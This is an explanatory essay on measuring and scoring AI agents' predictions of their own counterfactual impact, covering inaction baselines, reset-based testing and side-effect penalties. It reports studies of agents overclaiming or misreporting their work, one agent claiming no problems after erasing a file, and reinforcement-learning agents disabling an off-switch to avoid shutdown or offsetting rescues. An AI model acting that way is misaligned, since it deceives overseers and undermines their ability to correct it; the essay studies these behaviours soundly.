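# Scoring AI agents' estimates of their own counterfactual impact in resettable environments

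## What counterfactual impact is and why a reset makes it checkable

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens when somebody takes it and what would have happened if they had done nothing. Economists and medical statisticians want this quantity when they evaluate a policy or a drug, and it can be defined in the same way for an AI agent, which is an AI system, usually a language model connected to tools, that carries out a task by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe the usual loop, in which the model requests the use of a tool and a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the task ends. The agent's environment is whatever it can read or change during the task.

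In ordinary use, once an agent acts, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't. An environment is resettable if testers can save its state and restore it later, which lets them observe both outcomes. They save the state (a snapshot), let the agent act, and record what follows; this is the action branch. Then they restore the snapshot and run the environment again with the agent's action replaced by doing nothing; this is the no-action branch. The agent's impact estimate is its advance prediction of how much the two branches will end up differing, and testers can check it against the difference they measured.

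### A folder of 100 files

Suppose a folder holds 100 files, and a scheduled job is set to delete 10 temporary ones at noon, whatever else happens. At 11:00 the agent deletes 15 files, including 6 of those 10, so the job deletes only the remaining 4.

| Time | Files in the action branch | Files in the no-action branch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:59 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 11:30 | 85 | 100 | −15 |
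| 13:00 | 81 | 90 | −9 |

The folder shrinks from 100 files to 81, a change of 19, and the agent's log shows 15 deletions. The agent's counterfactual impact at 13:00 is 9 files. The change of 19 includes the 4 files that the job removed, and the 15 deletions include 6 files that would have been gone by 13:00 anyway.

All three counts are correct, and which one matters depends on what the folder's owner wants to know. An owner who never gave permission to delete anything can reasonably object to all 15 deletions, including the 6 that made no difference by lunchtime. Impact measures what the action changed, which is only part of what people mean by responsibility.

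The impact also depends on when the branches are compared. It was 15 files at 11:30 and fell to 9 at noon, with no further action by the agent, because the job made the other 6 files the same in both branches. It could grow again. If one of the 9 files held settings that some program reads at 15:00, the branches would start to diverge in new ways then. An estimate of "nine files" is therefore neither right nor wrong until it specifies the time of comparison, which is called the horizon.

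### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians write the two possible results as potential outcomes. Let Y be the number of files in the folder at 13:00. Y(1) is its value if the agent acts and Y(0) its value if the agent does not, so the effect of the action is

Y(1) − Y(0) = 81 − 90 = −9,

with a minus sign because files are missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave a standard account of this model, which he credited to the statistician Donald Rubin. Holland's version has a unit u (a patient, a pupil, a room), a treatment t and a control c, and the effect on that unit is Yt(u) − Yc(u). He stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. "The agent's impact" is therefore shorthand for the impact of acting compared with some particular alternative, the baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers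 to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call the do-nothing version the inaction baseline, and it is one of several that researchers have proposed.

Nobody can observe both a unit's outcome under treatment, Yt(u), and the same unit's outcome under control, Yc(u). Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. At the end of the year, there is a test score only for the course the student took.

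Holland saw two ways to make progress. The statistical way is to assign many children to the courses at random, compare the group means, and settle for an average effect, which may describe any particular child badly. The scientific way is to assume that certain things stay the same. If I flick a light switch and the light comes on, I believe I know both potential outcomes, because the room was dark a moment ago. That belief requires temporal stability (the unlit room would have given the same reading whenever I took it) and causal transience (having been dark and having been looked at did not change how the room responds later). Holland considered such assumptions untestable, though I would have reason to doubt them if the light had been flickering by itself all evening.

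In a real office, the folder meets neither condition. The 15 files the agent deleted stay deleted, so a second trial would not start from the same place. By 13:00 the noon job has run, so it is too late to find out what would have happened if the agent had left the folder alone that morning.

Restoring a snapshot brings back the files and, if the testers built the environment well, sets the clock back to 11:00. More importantly, the testers can then run the alternative and see what happens. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reaches an earlier point in an agent's run by re-executing its recorded actions from the start, and continues only if every observation matches the original byte for byte.

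A reset doesn't strictly solve Holland's problem, because the two outcomes still come from separate runs, and anything outside the snapshot, such as a remote server or a random draw, can differ between them. But Holland's experimenter had to assume that the first trial left no trace, whereas a tester with a snapshot erases the traces and then checks a claim about software, which is usually much easier to verify than a claim about a child or even a light bulb.

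Researchers in neighbouring fields use simulation for the same reason. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) notes that real driving yields only one outcome per episode. Its benchmark of 186 cases uses a driving simulator to rerun the same world with the car following the same path with different timing, while everything else replays identically. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), simulated shoppers respond to both versions of a marketing treatment, giving an effect for each individual shopper, which no real experiment can supply. These are effects on simulated shoppers, though. Against 67 historical tests, the simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing "positive". A reset makes the effect inside the test environment observable but doesn't show how well that environment matches the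 world.

### Three things that are not impact estimates

Before or after touching the folder, an agent might say any of the following:

- "I deleted 15 files." This is an action report.
- "There is a 90% chance that I will complete the clean-up." This is a success forecast.
- "At 13:00 the folder will hold 81 files." This is a state forecast.
- "At 13:00 the folder will hold 9 fewer files than if I had left it alone." Only this one is an impact estimate.

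Checking an action report requires a record of what the agent did, but not a second branch. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final messages with logs of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not opened every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports from real coding sessions. They also point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately and a finished one inaccurately. Even an accurate action report doesn't establish the agent's impact. "I deleted 15 files" is true, but a reader who takes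 15 as the difference the agent made by 13:00 will be off by 6.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines a success forecast as an estimate of the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given what the forecaster can see at the time. The paper compares such forecasts with results on 100 programming tasks. One model succeeded 22% of the time but, after reviewing the finished work, estimated its chance of success at 77% on average. Even a perfect success forecast can differ from the agent's impact. If the user asked only that the 6 temporary files be gone by 13:00, and they would have been deleted by then anyway, the agent would be certain to succeed but would have no impact on what the user asked for.

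State forecasts are the easiest to confuse with impact estimates, because the two contain the same information when nothing changes unless the agent acts. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, had models predict what a text-based household would show after each candidate action, then replayed the episode and executed the action to check the prediction. This check requires a replay, but not a branch in which the agent does nothing. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MongoBench*, asked models which records in a small database a query would match. Nothing else alters those records, so if the query were used to select records for deletion, the difference between the database before and after would equal the impact.

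When something else is also changing the folder, the two differ. To arrive at an impact of 9 files, the agent has to know about the noon job and forecast that the folder will hold 81 files if it acts and 90 if it doesn't. An agent that doesn't know about the job will forecast 85 and 100, and estimate an impact of 15. Errors can also cancel. An agent that wrongly believes the folder started with 120 files will forecast 101 and 110, which are both wrong, but still get the impact right.

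There is some evidence that the two skills differ in practice. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated worlds where other characters and processes carry on by themselves. In one kind of question, the model predicted everything that would change before its next decision. In another, it described how the world would now differ if its last action had been different. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and invented changes. GLM 5.3 Flash scored higher than Qwen-3.8 Flash on predicting changes (0.49 to 0.41) but lower on the what-if questions (0.32 to 0.42). *World Agent* concludes that the abilities are separable. I'd call that suggestive, since the test used only six simulated worlds. The what-if questions also compared one action with another rather than with inaction.

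### Why the estimate is worth having

In real use, nobody can run both branches. Before an irreversible action, its impact can only be predicted, and often only the agent is in a position to do so. The person asked to approve the action may have little information. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to the files on a machine. For example, an approval prompt may show a harmless-looking build command while a malicious dependency alters the user's settings. Of the cases where the reports made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss.

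Chen, Qiu and colleagues make the same case for databases, arguing that an agent that knows which records a query will touch can stop a bad one before it does damage. Writing a query doesn't guarantee that the agent knows this, since the three models that wrote test queries mispredicted between 10% and 31% of their own.

The estimate also helps people judge an agent's account afterwards. Right after erasing a file, one agent in the study by Zhong and colleagues announced that no problems had occurred. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and claim too much, such as by taking credit for all 19 files that vanished from the folder. Resettable environments let people test how far to trust these estimates before anyone has to rely on them.

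### What a valid check needs

Canale and Soulis built a test that has most of what is needed to score an agent's estimate of its own impact. They take a run in which an agent failed, restore the state just before a chosen step, substitute an action proposed by a second model, and let the original agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of five more continuations that keep the agent's original action. Without the subtraction, the second model would get credit for recoveries that the agent would have made by itself. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the models had to predict the size of its gain, and the comparison was with the original action rather than with inaction.

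Scoring an agent's own impact estimate requires a little more:

1. The agent states what it is estimating, over what horizon and against what alternative: "9 fewer files in this folder at 13:00 than if I do nothing."
2. The testers decide what doing nothing means before they run either branch. Skipping one deletion is different from never starting the agent.
3. They record the estimate before the agent sees a result from either branch, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues do with their predictions.
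4. Both branches start from the same state, and the testers verify this.
5. Nothing leaks from one branch into the other. An email that the agent really sent in the first run will still be in someone's inbox during the second.
6. The rest of the world keeps running in the no-action branch. Testers who compare the action branch with the saved snapshot, and never let the noon job run without the agent, will get 19 and mark a correct answer of 9 as wrong.
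7. Where chance plays a part, the testers use the same random draws in both branches or run each branch often enough to compare averages.
8. They measure the same things in both branches, at the same time on the environment's clock.

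## What "doing nothing" means

In the folder example, the agent acts once, and doing nothing means leaving the files alone. Doing nothing is harder to define for an agent that takes hundreds of actions, because each action changes what the agent sees and does next. Most of the existing work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. To keep agents from breaking things the reward didn't cover, researchers subtracted a penalty for changing the world. To calculate that penalty, they had to decide what to compare the world with.

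### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; bₜ₊₁),

where sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the agent's action and r is the reward for doing the task. The second term is the penalty: the distance d between the state the agent has brought about and a baseline state b at the same step, multiplied by a weight β. The distance might be, for example, the share of possible states that the agent has put out of reach. They compare three choices of b:

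- The starting-state baseline is bₜ = s₀, the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is bₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at step t if the agent had done nothing since step 0.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is bₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state at step t if the agent had acted normally until step t − 1 and then skipped its latest action.

The number in brackets is the step from which the agent is idle. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe the two inaction baselines as the result of following an idle policy from s₀ or sₜ₋₁.

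The stepwise version comes from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which points out that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit the agent's owners: it already does, processes now under way will make it do so, or people and processes will keep adjusting it in response to the agent.

In the folder, the starting-state baseline gives a difference of 19 files at 13:00 and the inaction baseline gives 9. Since the agent acts only once, the stepwise baseline also gives 9, as long as both branches keep running until 13:00.

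Krakovna and colleagues separate the baselines with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put. Suppose it does, and somebody makes the comparison after the time at which the vase would have fallen:

| Baseline | Vase in the baseline | Vase in the agent's run | Difference |
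|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Intact, on the belt | Intact, off the belt | Position only |
| Inaction | Broken | Intact, off the belt | Broken or intact |
| Stepwise inaction | Intact, off the belt | Intact, off the belt | None |

In the inaction baseline the vase breaks, so the agent incurs a penalty at every step that the real vase stays intact. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward of 50, and put the vase back so that it breaks. Researchers call this offsetting. Five of the eight versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues list for this test produced offsetting. Two others avoided it because they penalised only irreversible losses, and lifting a vase off a belt is reversible. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for the rescue only once, and putting the vase back would not reduce that penalty.

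The starting-state baseline handles the vase well, but only because the designers want the vase saved. If the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, the starting state contains an uneaten dish, and the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, which is called interference. Agents using two of the three distance measures did this and scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Turner and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the baseline of their own agent. The inaction version returned a rescued vase to the belt, the starting-state version blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and the stepwise version did neither.

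### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so little seems to have changed. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline also includes a vase on the belt, so the comparison doesn't count the breakage as the agent's effect.

Inaction rollouts close the gap by running the environment forward from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent idle, and comparing the results. The vase breaks in the first rollout and survives in the second, so the breakage counts against the action that caused it. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give the k-th step a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1, so distant effects count for less but are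 never ignored. In a test of impact estimates, the stated horizon determines which later effects count.

If the agent doesn't stay idle in both rollouts, its impact can be understated. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. Suppose we measure impact by how long the agent can stay on. If an agent that does nothing on the first step can still act on the second, it can disable the switch then, so disabling it on the first step appears to have an impact of only 1. If the agent has to stay idle, it is shut down, and the impact of disabling the switch is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the value of γ they used.

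Idle rollouts also connect the two inaction baselines. Let Fₖ be some quantity at the horizon, such as the number of files, when the agent takes its first k actions and is idle from then on. The impact of action k is Fₖ − Fₖ₋₁. If chance plays no part, the impacts of all n actions add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (Fₙ − Fₙ₋₁) = Fₙ − F₀,

which is the impact of the whole episode. The stepwise and inaction baselines therefore agree on the total, and the stepwise one divides it among the actions.

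### From a penalty to a right answer

The objections above are about bad incentives, because a baseline used in a penalty affects what the agent does. In a prediction test, the baseline determines which answer counts as correct. If the score depends only on accuracy, the agent gains nothing by keeping its impact small, and the objections that matter are about ambiguity in the baseline.

Offsetting mostly disappears as a problem, because "the vase is intact and would otherwise have broken" is a correct impact estimate and the agent has no incentive to break the vase. The opposite problem, that the stepwise baseline discourages useful tidying up, also mostly disappears. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the agent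 when the door opens, whether or not the agent then closes it, so the agent has no reason to close the door. A test can use signed differences, and an agent could correctly estimate that opening the door breaks one vase, closing it saves one, and the trip as a whole breaks none.

The agent no longer has an incentive to interfere, but the cause of that incentive still produces a measurement error, as with the 19 files. A tester can safely use the starting state as the baseline only when nothing but the agent can change the environment.

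Sensitivity to small disturbances causes problems for both uses. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different state than inaction would. A penalised agent then either stops acting or, if the designers lower the penalty, causes real damage that the penalty doesn't separate from noise. In a test, the true difference becomes a long list of trivial changes that nobody could have predicted. Describing the state more coarsely helps a little, but a small disturbance can still change something as coarse as the weather. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline's, averaged over outside disturbances. At the time, they knew of no impact penalty that did this.

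They also object to idle rollouts themselves. An agent that jumps and then has to stay idle can't prepare to land, so the rollout shows a fall that would never have happened. This objection applies fully here too, because the right answer depends on what the agent does after the action.

### How much of the agent to remove

Krakovna and colleagues define their no-op as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A language-model agent rarely has such an action, so testers have to construct one by removing a single action, everything the agent does, or the agent itself.

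The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the formula for a single action as ΔU(eᵢ) = U(τ) − U(τ[eᵢ → ∅]), where τ is the run, eᵢ is one event in it and U scores the outcome. It explains that researchers may delete, replace or neutralise the event, and that these can give different results. Deletion leaves a gap in the transcript that the model uses to decide what to do next. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids deletion because it puts the system in a situation unlike those it normally meets.

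Removing an agent's chosen action can lead it to choose another action instead of doing nothing. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the model. The agent kept acting, and in 38% of cases it hallucinated a choice. By the next step, the two runs selected the same page element only 28% of the time, and the wording of the pages they had reached overlapped by about half. This compares the chosen action with the agent's second choice. To compare it with inaction, testers could insert a "wait" action that returns only a notice that time has passed.

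Even a standard "null" operation may not mean inaction. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) lists five ways to intervene on a step: resample the agent's decision, force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit the history, or swap the model. The first, which Shah calls the null intervention, compares the action with what the same agent would typically have done.

Removing all of the agent's actions avoids leaving a gap in the transcript, but an idle agent can still affect its surroundings. Lindner and colleagues note that when Armstrong and Levinstein proposed the inaction baseline in 2017, they meant an agent that was never deployed. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes the difference between an idle agent and an absent one by using one set of transition probabilities for each action, including "stay", and a separate set for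 a world without the agent.

Their example is a grid on which some positions suit people better than others. With no agent, human activity moves the state one step towards the best position about 80% of the time. Expected value without the agent is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements people then make. A deployed agent that did nothing, by always choosing "stay", would hold the state where it was and get only the 4.1, which is 3.7 less than with no agent.

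### Replay or replan

Suppose that in the original run the agent deleted the 15 files at 11:00 and told its team at 11:05 that the clean-up was finished. The testers remove the deletion. They can then do one of three things with the rest of the run:

- Keep the agent idle after 11:00 in both branches. The difference at 13:00 is 9 files.
- Replay the recorded later actions. The difference is still 9 files, but in the no-action branch the agent announces a clean-up that never happened.
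- Let the agent replan. It sees that the files are still there, deletes them at 11:01, and the difference is 0.

Mahale gives a small model in which replaying and replanning both show an effect, but of different sizes. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the two values. In the original run both are 1, so the outcome is 1. Mahale then draws the retrieval again, and it is 0 half the time. With the tool call pinned at 1, the outcome in those cases is 0.5, for an average effect of −0.25. If the tool call can respond, using the same random draw as before, the outcome in those cases is 0 and the average effect is −0.5. Mahale calls these the direct and total effects, so half of the total effect comes from the agent's later decision.

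Pinning may replay actions that make little sense. When the new retrieval returns 0, the agent would have made the pinned tool call only 10% of the time. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how plausible the pinned actions are in cases where the earlier step changed.

Replanning introduces chance into the comparison. Shah warns that if the agent makes all its decisions again after an early step, even an irrelevant step can seem to have an effect, because the important later decisions can come out differently. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) describes a coding agent that read a test file at its third turn and then fixed a bug. In the alternative run, it read the documentation instead and failed. The paper cautions that one such pair doesn't establish what the action contributed. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), by contrast, deletes one of ten search results, lets the agent continue from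 the same history, and attributes every later difference to the missing document. That attribution is justified only if the agent would have behaved exactly the same way in a rerun with all ten results.

The restart itself may also change what the agent does. Canale and Soulis cancel out this effect by putting their comparison runs, which keep the original action, through the same restart.

The right method depends on who will use the estimate. Keeping the agent idle suits someone who wants to know what one deletion did to the folder. Someone deciding whether to block the deletion needs replanning, since a blocked agent will usually try something else. Replanning also makes the estimate harder to produce, because the agent has to predict its own later decisions as well as the environment.

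### Waiting, asking and looking

It seems better to treat a language-model agent's refusals and questions as actions with their own impacts than as inaction, and to keep "nothing" for cases when the agent sends no message or command. Waiting is the closest to inaction, although time passes and deadlines expire. Refusing usually sends somebody a message, and that person may then do the job themselves or give it to a different agent. Asking a question interrupts someone and may alert them to a problem. If testers count a question as inaction, an agent that prevented a disaster by asking "are you sure?" will have had no impact by definition.

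Read-only commands can have side effects, so testers should check what a command alters in their own environment before using it as a substitute for doing nothing. Recent evaluations of side effects in tool use have mostly concentrated on calls that change something. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) instead studies what it calls trap reads, where looking at something leaves the agent unable to make a change it needs to make for the rest of the episode. Ordinary software has milder versions, such as marking a message as read when someone opens it.

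### Whether everyone else may react

Removing an action also removes whatever other people and programs did in response to it, unless the testers hold those responses fixed. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* holds them fixed. Doing so works for predicting what the car's camera would have recorded, but it would give the wrong answer about whether braking made the driver behind brake too.

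Suppose an agent emails a manager, who then cancels a project. In the inaction baseline, the agent sends no email and the project continues, so the cancellation counts as part of the agent's impact. In the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the email is already part of the baseline when the manager decides, so the cancellation doesn't count. A penalty based on this baseline would give the agent a reason to get things done through other people. Penalising every human reaction would give it a reason to stop people from reacting. Testing the agent's estimates creates neither incentive, but the testers still have to decide whether the cancelled project belongs in the estimate.

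An environment can also hold human reactions fixed without anyone noticing. If a simulated colleague sends the same scripted reply whatever the agent does, an agent that correctly predicts how a real colleague would respond will misestimate its impact in that environment.

### Two hard cases

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel at any moment leads to a crash. An agent penalised only for effects that inaction wouldn't have had could therefore spill coffee all over the car without consequence. Lindner and colleagues add that measuring inaction from the start of the episode doesn't help if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

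When an agent drives a car, inaction is well defined for a test, and "I prevented a crash" is correct. But it is also correct for nearly every driver who stays on the road, so it is little evidence of how well the agent drove. Dividing the impact among single actions is also a problem. Suppose a journey needs 1,000 steering corrections, each to get round a bend, and Fₖ is the outcome at the end if the agent makes the first k corrections and then stays idle. F₀ to F₉₉₉ are all crashes and only F₁₀₀₀ is a safe arrival, so comparing each outcome with the one before gives the final correction credit for the whole trip. It is much more sensible to measure a correction's effect by skipping only that correction and letting the agent steer again afterwards.

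The second case is a task that someone else would have done. An agent restarts a failed server at 9:00, and the engineer on call would have restarted it at 9:10. Measured at 9:05, the agent's impact is a working server. Measured at 10:00, it is ten minutes of avoided downtime and whatever followed from that. If the engineer is asleep because the agent is on the rota, the impact also depends on whether the comparison is with an idle agent, which would leave the server down, or with no agent, in which case the engineer would have fixed it.

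Many test environments contain no such engineer. Canale and Soulis checked 720 generated instances of their simulated office tasks and found that an agent that does nothing fails every one. This is a sensible check for a benchmark of task success, but the result means that the agent's impact on task success in this environment, compared with inaction, is the same as its success. A good forecast of success would therefore look like a good estimate of impact. Testing whether an agent understands what would have happened without it requires some tasks that get done even when the agent does nothing.

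### A sensible default instead of inaction

The driving case suggests comparing the agent with a reasonable default policy. Krakovna and colleagues propose following the road. For office work, Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, pairs each risky action with a safer one that keeps the same intent: saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed change instead of dropping a database table. Chen wants insurers to price actions one at a time, and defines the price as

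c(a) = ρ(L after a) − ρ(L after a⁰),

where a is the action, a⁰ is the safe default, L is the eventual loss and ρ is a measure of risk. The same continuation policy follows both.

This is useful because it compares the action with something a competent person might actually have done, and isolates the part of the outcome that depends on letting the agent go further. Chen also requires the parties to fix the default before anyone sees the price, since an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick the default that made the action look cheapest. Testers have the same reason to settle the baseline before they run either branch.

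The reply is that a default policy needs a counterfactual too. If the default for "pay invoice" is "draft the payment for approval", the outcome depends on whether the approver signs, so the testers have to simulate the approver. Similarly, if a car's default is to follow the road, the outcome depends on how other drivers react to it. Chen's price is well defined only after someone has fixed the default, the continuation policy, the risk measure, the boundary of what counts and the models of the environment, and Chen does not claim that it is unique.

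A default also builds in a judgement about what the agent should have been doing. Krakovna and colleagues say that a default like following the road is hard to define independently of the task, and Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge can be slow and isn't always feasible. A bad default can also hide harm. If the usual clean-up script deletes the same 15 files, an agent that deletes them has no impact relative to the script, even if the owner wanted them kept.

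Inaction is usually the better baseline for work on files, databases and messages, because most of them are unharmed if left alone for an hour. When an agent steers a car or runs a chemical plant, comparing it with inaction is of very little use for judging how well it performed. Testers can use more than one baseline in a resettable environment by running a third branch from the same snapshot. They can then ask a driving agent for two estimates of its impact, one compared with nobody steering and the other compared with a system that keeps the car in its lane.

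## How the difference between two runs is measured

The choice of baseline determines which two runs testers compare. They still have to decide what the agent should estimate, which could be a list of everything that differs or a single number for how serious the differences are. Researchers have built both kinds of measure, mostly to penalise agents or grade their work.

### The raw state difference

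The simplest measure is the state difference, the list of recorded items whose values differ between two states. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) defines it for databases, where every record has a primary key, an identifier that stays the same when the contents change. A record whose key appears in only one of the two states is an addition or a deletion, and a record that appears in both with different contents is a modification. The paper compares the states before and after a run, but the same method works equally well for two branches at the same moment. For the folder at 13:00, the state difference is 9 deleted files.

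Comparing the two branches may also turn up many differences besides the deleted files. Suppose the agent opened all 100 files before choosing which to delete. The 81 surviving files then have different "last opened" times in the two branches, so the list of differences has 90 entries, of which 9 are deletions and 81 are timestamps. An agent that predicted only the deletions would get an F1 score of 0.18, while one that predicted only the timestamps would get 0.95.

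Testers therefore leave some fields out of the comparison. Pysklo and colleagues ignore fields such as the time a record was last updated. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) drops four items from its snapshots, including a clock reading and the state of the random-number generators. Each omission is a judgement about what matters. The time a temporary file was last opened usually doesn't matter, but the time stamped on a tax return can determine whether someone pays a fine.

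Changes that the agent undoes cause the opposite problem. If it deletes a shared file at 11:00 and restores it at 11:20, the state difference at 13:00 is empty. A colleague may have looked for the file at 11:10 and given up, but the state difference includes this only if the environment simulates the colleague and records what they did next. A horizon between 11:00 and 11:20 would reveal the missing file, and so would a log of the agent's actions. But if the agent replaces the file with an identical copy under a new key, the state difference contains one deletion and one addition, even though the folder would look the same to anyone who opened it.

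Even a well-chosen list gives every entry the same weight, so losing a thesis counts the same as losing a cached thumbnail. Researchers who wanted to penalise side effects needed to measure how serious each change was, without writing down the value of every object in advance. They did this by measuring what a change makes impossible or difficult to do afterwards.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from how easily an agent can get from one state to another. The reachability of state y from state x is

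R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γᵣ is a discount of at most 1. If y is one step away and γᵣ = 0.9, the reachability is 0.9. If the agent can never get there, it is 0. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

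where s is the state the agent has brought about and s′ is the baseline state.

Suppose a world has one file and two states, "present" and "gone", and the agent can delete the file in one step but can't restore it. Before the deletion, the reachability of "present" is 1 and that of "gone" is 0.9. Afterwards they are 0 and 1. The reachability of "present" has fallen by 1, and the rise for "gone" counts as no loss, so the distance is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. If the agent can restore the file from a recycle bin in one step, the reachability of "present" falls only to 0.9, and the distance is (0.1 + 0)/2 = 0.05.

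Relative reachability replaced a cruder measure, unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Unreachability gives the maximum penalty of 1 to every irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures on a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box into a corner leaves it stuck permanently, while pushing it sideways takes a little longer but lets the agent move it again. Neither push is strictly reversible, since the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The agent therefore took the shorter route and jammed the box in the corner when the penalty was unreachability, but took the longer route when it was relative reachability.

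Relative reachability grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose the agent can delete any of n files and restore none of them, and let γᵣ = 1. There are 2ⁿ possible states, one for each combination of surviving files. After k deletions the agent can still reach 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them, so the distance is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. One deletion scores 0.5, two score 0.75 and nine score 0.998, so losing ninety files scores almost the same as losing nine. The score also doesn't depend on which files are lost. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights learned from human feedback.

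The measure also depends on what the agent could undo, whether or not it actually does so. With γᵣ = 1, a file in the recycle bin counts as no loss, even if nobody ever restores it. Only the agent's own ability counts, and an agent with an administrator's password may be able to restore a file that the file's owner can't. Krakovna and colleagues note that the discount reflects only the time needed to reach a state, so a one-step recovery that costs $5,000 would count the same as a free one.

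The measure doesn't solve the timestamp problem either. If the environment keeps a log that can't be erased, each new line makes every state without that line permanently unreachable. Testers would first have to remove such fields from the state description. The exact calculation is also feasible only for small environments, because it needs the reachability between every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues say this is impractical for anything more complex than their grids. Even a folder of 100 files has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states if each file is either present or absent.

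### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replace the states with goals. Their agent has its main reward R and also a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, which it never tries to maximise. For each of these it learns Qᵢ(s, a), the total discounted reward it could collect if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. The impact of an action is the change in these totals compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

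Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

To make the size of the penalty independent of the units of reward, they divide it by Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s),

with λ setting how cautious it is.

In the earlier example of a single file that the agent can delete but not restore, the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Two auxiliary goals each give a reward of 1 per step, one when the step begins with the file present and the other when it begins with the file gone.

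| Auxiliary goal | Q if the agent deletes | Q if it waits | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| File present | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| File gone | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

An agent that waits can still collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the first goal, while one that deletes the file gets only the first payment of 1, a difference of 9. For the second goal, waiting delays the payments by one step, a difference of 0.9. The two differences add up to a penalty of 9.9, which is divided by the scale of 18.1 to give an impact of 0.55. With a recycle bin, both differences are 0.9 and the impact falls to 0.10.

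About a tenth of the penalty for the permanent deletion comes from the second goal, which the deletion made easier. Relative reachability would ignore that gain. Turner and colleagues count it because an agent that gains abilities can be dangerous too. An agent that disables its off-switch to avoid shutdown loses no abilities and gains many, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. In their test, the agents with loss-only penalties disabled the switch, while the agent with the absolute penalty left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an absolute penalty also discourages an agent from making improvements people want.

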